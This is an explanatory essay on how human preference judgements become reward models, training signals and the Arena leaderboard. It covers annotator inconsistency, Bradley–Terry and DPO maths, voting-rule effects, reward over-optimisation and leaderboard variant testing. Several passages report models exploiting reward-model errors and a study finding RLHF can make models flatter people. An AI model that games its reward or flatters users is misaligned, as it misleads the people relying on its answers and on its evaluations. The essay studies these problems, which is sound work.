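Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much random sets of that person's scores varied. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as "harmful".

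Drawing annotators only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, so removing the less consistent annotators changed closer to 11% of the verdicts. Many of the requests are borderline, so removing a random half of the annotators would probably change some verdicts too, but the paper doesn't report how many.

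The more consistent annotators also gave higher harm scores, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the effects of inconsistency don't average out, because it pushes verdicts towards leniency. But PluriHarms includes mild and serious requests on the same theme. An annotator who reads each one closely will give a wide range of scores within a theme, while one who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous will look both consistent and strict. The filter may therefore remove some of the most careful people. Nobody has shown that a model trained on the filtered ratings would be better, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as an open question.

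### Choices that people don't recognise

Wu's experiment is closer to what developers do, because it used comparisons. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. Annotators failed to object in 91% of these cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps.

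Some participants defended the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. After the swap, this participant praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, for being "specific and accurate".

This shows that people keep poor track of their choices, but not that they chose at random. Someone may prefer one reply for a good reason and forget it within minutes. Some explanations fitted the original choice rather than the answer on the screen, and 40% of participants showed some sign of noticing the swap. Those who noticed may have assumed that the website had made a mistake and carried on. A direct test would have shown people the same pairs again, without deception, to see whether they chose the same way.

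Wu also estimated how many bad labels it takes to damage training, by randomly reversing labels in a public collection of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on the results. For a small model, reversing about a sixth of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. For a larger model, it took about a third. A random choice matches the true preference half the time, so reversing a sixth of the labels is equivalent to making a third of the choices at random. Reward models can therefore tolerate a fairly large share of random choices.

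However, the damage is hard to see. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy in predicting comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the easiest 30% left it largely intact. Annotators are presumably most likely to lack a firm preference on the hardest pairs.

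### Whether better statistics would solve the problem

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that statisticians have had tools for handling unreliable answers for decades. The Bradley–Terry model can take an extra parameter for each annotator's reliability, and more complex models can allow for ambiguous items. Inconsistent choices can also carry information. If someone picks answer A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on that preference can be defensible.

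They reply that adding parameters treats different problems as one. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the form where it produces artefacts. They add that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean in one direction, such as towards leniency.

The second point is weak, since a statistical model can include a lean, and the evidence for this particular lean depends on a questionable measure of inconsistency. The first is stronger because, if each annotator judges each pair only once, a model can show that an annotator often disagrees with the others but not whether she has a stable minority preference or none. To find out, developers would need to repeat some questions, which is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation job.

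### Confident answers

Repeating questions would not help when a preference is stable but misleading. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error in chatbots' answers but give too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. In experiments that varied how assertive the answers were, annotators preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also distorted their judgements of which answers contained errors. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive.

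These results concern models that are now several generations old. PRISM offers some later evidence in the same direction, though it isn't a replication. Participants gave lower scores to answers containing disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and lower scores still to refusals. Together, the style features that Kirk and colleagues examined explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

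Machine translation researchers had run into similar difficulties earlier. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) reports that crowdworkers' ratings of translations matched experts' ratings poorly, sometimes less closely than automatic measures did. Their pairwise rankings also often failed to produce a consistent order.

An annotator who chooses a confident but false answer may really prefer it. Her choice is correct information if the developer wants to know what people like, but a mistake if the developer wants to know which answer is true.

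### What counts as a mistake

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of what annotators contribute. On the first, they extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. On the second, they provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. On the third, they have some authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. The account a developer adopts determines which choices count as mistakes and how to look for them.

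| What the choice is | When it is a mistake | Whom to recruit | How to check the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's judgement | The developer would have chosen differently | People who judge as the developer does | Compare them with the developer's own answers |
| Evidence about a fact | It is false, even if everyone agrees with it | People who know the subject | See whether independent annotators agree |
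| Evidence about a community's views | It misrepresents what people there think | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Agreement is no test, because the community may be divided |
| Exercise of authority | It falls outside any reasonable reading of the question | A random or representative sample | Agreement is no test, because people may legitimately differ |

OpenAI took the first approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers let their annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" and didn't select them for agreement. Coyne classes this as evidence, though letting annotators decide what a word means also looks a little like giving them authority. His example of authority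 is the experiment in which users chose a jury to judge toxic comments.

How much non-attitudes matter also depends on which of these accounts applies. An annotator who is extending the developer's judgement doesn't need her own opinion. She can find a goldfish poem uninteresting and still apply a guideline to prefer regular metre. If she is giving evidence about a drug dose, only her accuracy matters. But if developers treat her clicks as public opinion or as a vote, they count a view she doesn't hold. Constructed preferences are less of a problem for the authority account, since jurors also form their views during a trial. But jurors hear both sides and discuss the case before deciding, while an annotator may spend a minute on each item.

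Coyne recommends separating the questions and choosing an account for each. Developers can reasonably decide their model's tone themselves, but a question about medication needs people with relevant knowledge. What counts as offensive should depend on the community's views, and a representative group should decide how a model handles political controversies. This would cost more than asking which answer is better, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting results.

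Many instructions don't tell annotators which role they have. OpenAI asked its annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the public. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. The vagueness also allows developers to misdescribe the result. If a company drops annotators who disagree with it and then presents its model as the product of human preferences, it shifts responsibility for its own decisions onto the people it hired to imitate those decisions.

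## Reward: how pairwise choices become a training signal

To train a model on people's choices, developers need a score for every answer the model might write, but annotators can compare only a tiny fraction of those answers. To get these scores, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other. These assumptions can lead to bad results even when every recorded choice reflects a real preference.

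### From choices to scores

Give each answer a positive number for its strength, and suppose that its chance of winning a comparison equals its share of the combined strength. An answer with strength 3 then beats an answer with strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as exp(r), where r is the answer's score, gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

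Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the expression on the right. This is the logistic function of the difference in scores, written σ(r(A) − r(B)). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 5 wins more than 99%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

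The same formula follows if each annotator sees each answer's true score plus random noise and picks whichever answer looks better. On this reading, annotators who disagree are making noisy observations of one shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this makes annotators interchangeable.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, they compute a loss:

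loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss, so confident mistakes change the model much more than pairs it already predicts well. Because one set of parameters produces all the scores, the model can also score answers that nobody has compared.

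The language model is then trained to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

r(answer) − λ ln[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

Here π(answer) is the probability that the model gives this answer, π₀(answer) is the same probability before this training, and λ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, making an answer 100 times as likely lowers the reward by about 0.46 points. Developers want the penalty because the reward model learned from answers like those of the starting model, and its scores are less reliable for very different text. With unlimited training, the best possible model would give each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

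Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this last fact to skip the separate reward model. If the trained model's probabilities depend on the rewards in a known way, developers can calculate the rewards from the probabilities. An answer's reward is λ ln[π(answer) / π₀(answer)], plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The loss uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels. Developers can therefore put the probabilities into the loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat DPO and training with a separate reward model as equivalent under idealised conditions, so DPO also has the problems that come from combining different people's choices.

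### What one number hides

Suppose people are choosing between two answers, A and B, and we could measure what each answer is worth to them:

| Group | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefer A | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Strongly prefer B | 40% | 0 | 5 |

If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model fits this by setting σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, so A scores higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But A's average value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, so B gets the lower score even though it is worth more than three times as much on average.

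Training then exaggerates the population's 60 to 40 split. With λ at 0.1, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would give A, the majority's choice, about 98% of the time.

The example assumes that people always pick their favourite. Gölz and colleagues instead suppose that people with weak preferences sometimes choose the other answer, following the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values. The 60% would then choose A only 73% of the time, the 40% would almost always choose B, and A would win just 44% of comparisons. B would get the higher score, because how consistently people choose their favourite depends on how strongly they prefer it. But this effect levels off when preferences are strong. If B were worth 500 to the minority instead of 5, the result would hardly change, since they already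 choose B nearly every time. And if the minority were 30% instead of 40%, A would win 51% of comparisons even though B was still worth twice as much on average.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic hypothetical example, in which a company makes a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most of them come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users get shorter answers, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

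Recorded comparisons usually leave out how strong each preference was and why the annotator held it. They also leave out the instructions she was given, how many pairs she had already judged, and other circumstances of the choice. Nor do they record who she is, including facts that would explain the choice, such as her income.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call this kind of missing information hidden context. Losing it may not matter much for some purposes. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) measures how well different kinds of feedback predict the majority preference in a public dataset. A plain choice between two answers carried most of the useful information, and numerical scores and written comments added only a little. This is a good reason to collect simple choices when the aim is to find out what the majority prefers, but it doesn't help with the example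 above, where the majority prefers A even though B is worth more. A developer there would need to know how strongly people prefer an answer, and the written comments did contain information about that.

### A voting rule inside the training loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win, on average, against the other answers in the pool.

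Once training has finished, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count, which here means their average win rate. Suppose the model predicts that an answer wins 50% of its comparisons on average, but the answer actually wins 60%. Raising its score would reduce the loss, so training hasn't finished. When training has finished, the predicted and actual average win rates are equal for every answer. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so it must also have a higher actual win rate. This argument assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a model that can give each answer any score.

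Suppose there are three answers. Sixty per cent of people rank them A, B, C, and forty per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to both of the others. This may be sensible, since nobody ranks B last and 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that many people find acceptable, while its critics complain that it rewards blandness.

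It is harder to defend how much the result depends on which other answers are in the pool, since that has nothing to do with anyone's opinion of A and B. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. Developers fill the pool by sampling answers from a language model, which often repeats the same answer in slightly different words. Adding these near-copies can change the scores of the other answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

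The same opinions can also produce different models, depending on whether developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Many do, and train only on the winners, which amounts to using a different voting rule, the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins its votes against both B and C, so A now gets the highest reward. People can also manipulate the result by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A, their favourite, would get the highest reward.

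Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward still ranks answers by average value if people's opinions vary in the same way around every answer. But they also prove that no method can recover that ranking from comparisons alone in every case, at least if people always choose their favourite. The 60/40 example shows why. A second population could split 60 to 40 in the same way, but with each person's favourite worth exactly 1 to them. The two populations would produce identical comparisons, but B has the higher average value in the first and A in the second. Any method that uses only the comparisons must give both populations the same ranking, so it will be wrong about one of them.

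Measuring the strength of people's preferences would still leave a moral question. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares most about the people who do worst will choose the first answer. More data cannot settle whether that priority is right. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use the theory of voting to decide whose feedback to collect, what kind to ask for and how to combine it.

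Maximising average value is also open to objection. Saying that B is worth 5 to one person and A is worth 1 to another assumes that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences, which is controversial among economists. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting everyone's choice equally, however strongly they feel, is a respectable moral position with a long history in elections, but a developer who adopts it by choosing a loss function does so without having to defend it.

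### How much annotators disagree

These problems matter because annotators often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in two datasets that developers use to train reward models. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the team inferred their preferences from the differences between scores. Excluding cases where every annotator was nearly indifferent, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

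The team also computed weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both low by the usual standards for labelled data.

The researchers read a sample of the contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The most common was length, which contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. When two models were asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53, and annotators were divided over which answer was better. The request was ambiguous in about a fifth of cases. When one user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model introduced itself as a database and the other displayed a command prompt. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the MultiPref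 cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste rather than mistakes. That seems right for necklaces, but they agreed only moderately with each other on the causes (a kappa just under 0.6), and an annotator may prefer a long answer without noticing that it is wrong. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators agreed with subject experts only about 70% of the time, so some of what looks like taste is probably lack of knowledge.

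Standard reward models score contested pairs much like easy ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict scores on the 1-to-5 scale. When annotators agreed on the better answer, the model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was still 1.34 points. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to prefer the higher-scoring answer almost as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree.

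A comparison also forces annotators to pick a winner even when they would be happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants which answers were acceptable. They used 107 prompts about local matters, each with three answers and judged by three people. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority, and the researchers argue that training towards a single winner discards the other acceptable answers. Their clearest example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, including Sabah and Sarawak.

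The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers, and doesn't show that they agreed on which answers deserved it. They accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers. The researchers also didn't train a reward model, which could in principle give two acceptable answers nearly the same score. A simpler result supports their argument better. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of the individual judgements, and a form that asks only which answer is better can't record that.

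### Rewards that keep the disagreement

One proposed repair is for the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which is wider where people disagree more. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The reward model's training data didn't show which criterion applied to each comparison. They then used prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from chatbots, and checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

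An ordinary reward model got this wrong on 25% of the prompts. The models that predicted a range did slightly worse, at 31% and 32%, when the researchers compared the middle of the ranges. But when they compared the bottom of the ranges, which marks down any answer that some annotators might have strongly rejected, the better of the two models was wrong on only 13%. It picked the more helpful answer to harmless questions 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these reward models.

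Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to detect contested pairs. They measured how often a model ranked a contested pair as more divisive than an uncontested one, where guessing would give 50%. On MultiPref, an ordinary reward model scored 46% and theirs scored 62%, with no loss of accuracy in predicting people's choices. Theirs was better but still far from reliable. Their method also required several annotators per pair and a record of how strong each one's preference was, and many datasets have neither.

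A developer who knows that an answer is contested still has to decide what to do about it. Marking down anything that some people reject is sensible for instructions on making a weapon, but doing the same for political questions could produce a chatbot that says nothing anyone might object to. A wide range of scores for the Pell Grant paragraph would show that students disagree about it, but not, by itself, which students had more to lose.

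Other researchers have proposed giving each group of users its own reward and training the model to do as well as possible for whichever group does worst. This is meant to protect minorities, but it helps the group with less to gain, which can be the majority. In the 60/40 example, the 60% who prefer A get at most 1, while the 40% who prefer B can get 5. Under this rule, the model should give A five times out of six, which leaves both groups with an average of 0.83. Developers would also have to decide which groups count and collect personal information to find out who belongs to them.

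Personalised rewards avoid the conflict when a model can give different people different answers. If the model could tell the two groups apart, it could give A to the first and B to the second, and the average value would rise to 2.6. This would work well for the length of an answer about necklaces, but less well for a request for dangerous information, because the people at risk are not the ones asking. The evidence for both approaches is limited. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on them relied on simulated disagreements, in which researchers decided in advance what people would disagree about and how often.

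Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and trains a model so that no rival model's answers would beat its own in more than half of comparisons. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model can give each answer some of the time. Gölz and colleagues compared the best achievable average value with what each method achieves in the worst case. When the starting model limits how far training can go, the gap can grow exponentially for the usual method as people choose more consistently, but only in proportion for Nash learning. These are mathematical guarantees about extreme cases, and they don't show how large the difference would be for a real chatbot.

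Asking each annotator for slightly more information may be the cheapest improvement. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between two passionate camps, since each answer wins half the time in both. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, given some assumptions about how preferences are structured, but developers would have to record which choices came from the same person. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

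### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

A reward model can also fail because it predicts people's choices imperfectly, and training favours the answers it overrates. If a model writes a thousand answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, that answer will probably be good, but the reward model will also tend to have overrated it. The harder the developer pushes for a high reward, the larger this overrating becomes. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

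Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the effect grows. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had this reference model label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

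The learned reward kept rising as optimisation went on. The reference reward rose at first, levelled off, and then fell. The curves followed simple formulas, where d is the square root of the standard measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model:

best-of-n: reference reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: reference reward = d(a − b·ln d)

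For best-of-n, the reference reward peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance, the answers are no better than at the start, although the learned reward has kept rising. The researchers fitted this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons moved the peak further out and made it higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Penalizing drift from the starting model made training settle at an earlier point on the curve, much as stopping early would, but didn't produce better answers for the same amount of drift. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their settings.

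Random errors in the reward model can explain why the reference reward levels off, but not why it falls. If the errors were well-behaved noise, answers with a higher learned reward would still be better on average, though by less than the learned reward implied. The fall suggests that optimisation favours kinds of answers that the reward model systematically misjudges. Gaps in the comparisons are one likely cause. Yan and colleagues built a toy problem with eight prompts, eight possible answers and an annotator who never made a mistake. For each prompt, they compared the right answer with only two of the wrong ones. The resulting reward model was still very inaccurate, and the model trained on it also performed badly.

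*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods such as DPO also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit, and that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits them well. Models are known to gain reward by writing longer answers that aren't more useful, but correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting one bias in a reward shifts optimisation pressure to others.

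Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of ln M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of drift the developer allows. Allowing more drift than the data support risks over-optimisation, and allowing less wastes some of the data. They tested the formula's data term with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best result.

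This implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M by only about 40%. The exact shape of the curve remains uncertain, since a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, but under both formulas each further improvement needs many times more data. Like Gao and colleagues, the team used a reward model in place of people. They selected or reweighted answers the language model had already written instead of retraining it.

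Some changes make the reward harder to exploit. Yan and colleagues trained a reward model with several outputs that can give the same answer different scores. They combined the most confident score with the lowest one, so an answer that scored highly on only some of the outputs earned less reward. They report better results than ordinary training on several benchmarks and more stability in long runs. Combining scores helps less when all the outputs make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same comparisons.

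Over-optimisation remains a practical concern, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to test the finished model on new human judgements rather than rely on a high reward. If people rate its answers lower than before, that is the clearest sign that training has gone too far. But this test only catches answers that exploit the reward model's errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a reward model with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and finds that training can still make a model more likely to flatter people if annotators tend to choose flattering answers. The same annotators would rate that model highly in a new test.

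## Rankings: how votes become a public leaderboard

Arena, the best-known place where people judge finished models, is a public website that ranks them by visitors' votes. A visitor writes a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

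This avoids some weaknesses of paid annotation. The voter wrote the prompt, so they know what they wanted, and they aren't hurrying through a batch of items for money. Visitors also keep writing new questions, so developers can't easily train on them in advance. But visitors can vote as soon as they have read the answers, before acting on either. The man with the headache could vote for the dark-room reply hours before anyone knew he had a bleed.

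Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, turned into a company in 2025, and took its present name in January 2026. In June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard, and The Next Web (2026) noted that developers consult the rankings before they release models. Constantin also reports that Arena's revenue has reached $100 million a year. Arena earns this money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so many of its customers are companies whose models it ranks. In October investors put in another $200 million, which valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation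 Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

### From votes to points

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, as reward models do, but gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. It then rescales the scores to look like Elo ratings, which chess players use. If model A leads model B by D points, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

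Solving for D gives the lead that corresponds to a win rate of p:

D = 400 × log₁₀[p / (1 − p)]

A model that wins 60% of its votes against another has odds of 1.5 to 1, which makes its lead about 70 points. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. Small leads hardly matter to a user, since a model with a 10-point lead wins only about 51 votes in 100.

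As with reward models, only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 1,400 is not by itself evidence that a model's answers are good.

The scores are also uncertain. For a model that wins about half its votes, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of score. After 1,200 votes, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.4 percentage points, or 10 points of score, and halving that error takes four times as many votes. Since November 2025, Arena has shown each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks it could plausibly have.

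Some models also receive far more votes than others. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of ranking methods in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating method used in competitive video gaming, worked better with uneven numbers. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that in July 2025 Arena partly addressed the imbalance by giving more weight to rare comparisons and less to common ones. This widened the margins of error, so more models tied.

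Arena also discards some votes before it computes the scores. It limits how many votes it keeps on prompts that many visitors repeat, which removes about 10% of all votes, and it drops conversations in which a visitor tries to get a model to reveal its name. Since September 2025 it has filtered out voters with statistically anomalous voting patterns, on the grounds that they vote arbitrarily. This should remove many of the non-attitudes that are a problem in paid annotation, though it could also exclude sincere voters with unusual tastes.

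### Length, layout and tone

In 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, noticed that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. The group suspected that visitors were rewarding answers for how they looked. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) reports that the rankings changed once the group adjusted for length and for markdown, the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold type.

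The adjustment adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × style difference)

The style difference could be how much longer A's answer is than B's. Fitting the formula to all the votes estimates b along with the models' scores. This works because each model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one, so the votes contain information about how length affects voters' choices when the models stay the same.

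Suppose a model usually gives longer answers than a rival and wins 60% of the votes between them, a lead of 70 points. If length alone would turn an even match into a 55% win rate, it accounts for 35 of those points, leaving an adjusted lead of 35.

Arena later extended the method to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed that newer models had become more emotionally expressive, and added each answer's emoji count and positivity to the formula. The data company Scale AI runs a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025). In August 2025, Arena found that style had a different effect for models that search the web, and it left the leaderboard for those models unadjusted while it studied why.

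These adjustments can remove too much. If a good explanation of a tax rule needs four paragraphs, long answers will win partly because they are better, and a model that writes them will lose credit it deserves. Arena concedes a similar problem with tone, since positive answers may also tend to be good ones. The adjustments can also remove too little, because they only cover features somebody has thought to count, such as headings and emojis, and miss others, such as unjustified confidence.

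They also can't help a voter who doesn't notice a mistake. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had bad grammar. It proposed rating accuracy separately from other qualities. This made language models better at grading, especially on facts, but didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers may not have known the facts.

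### The best of 27 variants

The most serious criticism of Arena came in April 2025 from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed two million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose that they started the study after noticing that Cohere's model seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

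*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some developers tested many versions of a model on Arena under code names and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The paper found no private tests by academic labs.

This can raise a score even if no variant is better than any other. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and Arena measures each one with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 normally distributed scores is on average about two standard errors above the mean, so the winning variant will score about 20 points too high by luck. Those 20 points correspond to only three extra votes in a hundred, but they can lift a model past several close rivals.

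Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. This is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points and two copies of one model will often differ by 17. But a developer who can choose which score to publish can gain an advantage from noise alone.

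The two sides also disagreed about how big the advantage is. Singh and colleagues' simulations put it at about 100 points from testing 10 variants but about 50 points from testing 20, which can't both follow from the same assumptions. LMArena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. After 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the top score among 50 equally good variants would be about 14 points too high.

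A developer could gain 100 points from 10 variants only if their scores spread by about 65 points, far more than noise alone would produce. Most of the gain would therefore reflect real differences in how much voters like the variants. LMArena argues that a benchmark should work this way because it helps developers find their best model. The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes come in. A score 20 points too high after 1,200 votes will be about 10 points too high after 2,400 and 5 after 4,800.

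This is a good reply to the charge that chance inflates the scores. It is less reassuring if what voters like differs from what makes a model useful, because repeated testing then helps developers find the variant that wins the most votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. Users who compared the two noticed that the experimental version wrote much longer answers, full of emojis.

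Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could examine them, and added the downloadable version to the site, where it entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

Random error is much too small to explain a fall of 30 places. Visitors liked one version of Maverick much more than the other, apparently because Meta had tuned the experimental one for conversation. The episode doesn't show that the experimental version was worse at anything, and some people may really have preferred talking to it. But anyone who chose Maverick because of its rank got a different version from the one visitors had voted for.

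### Who gets the data

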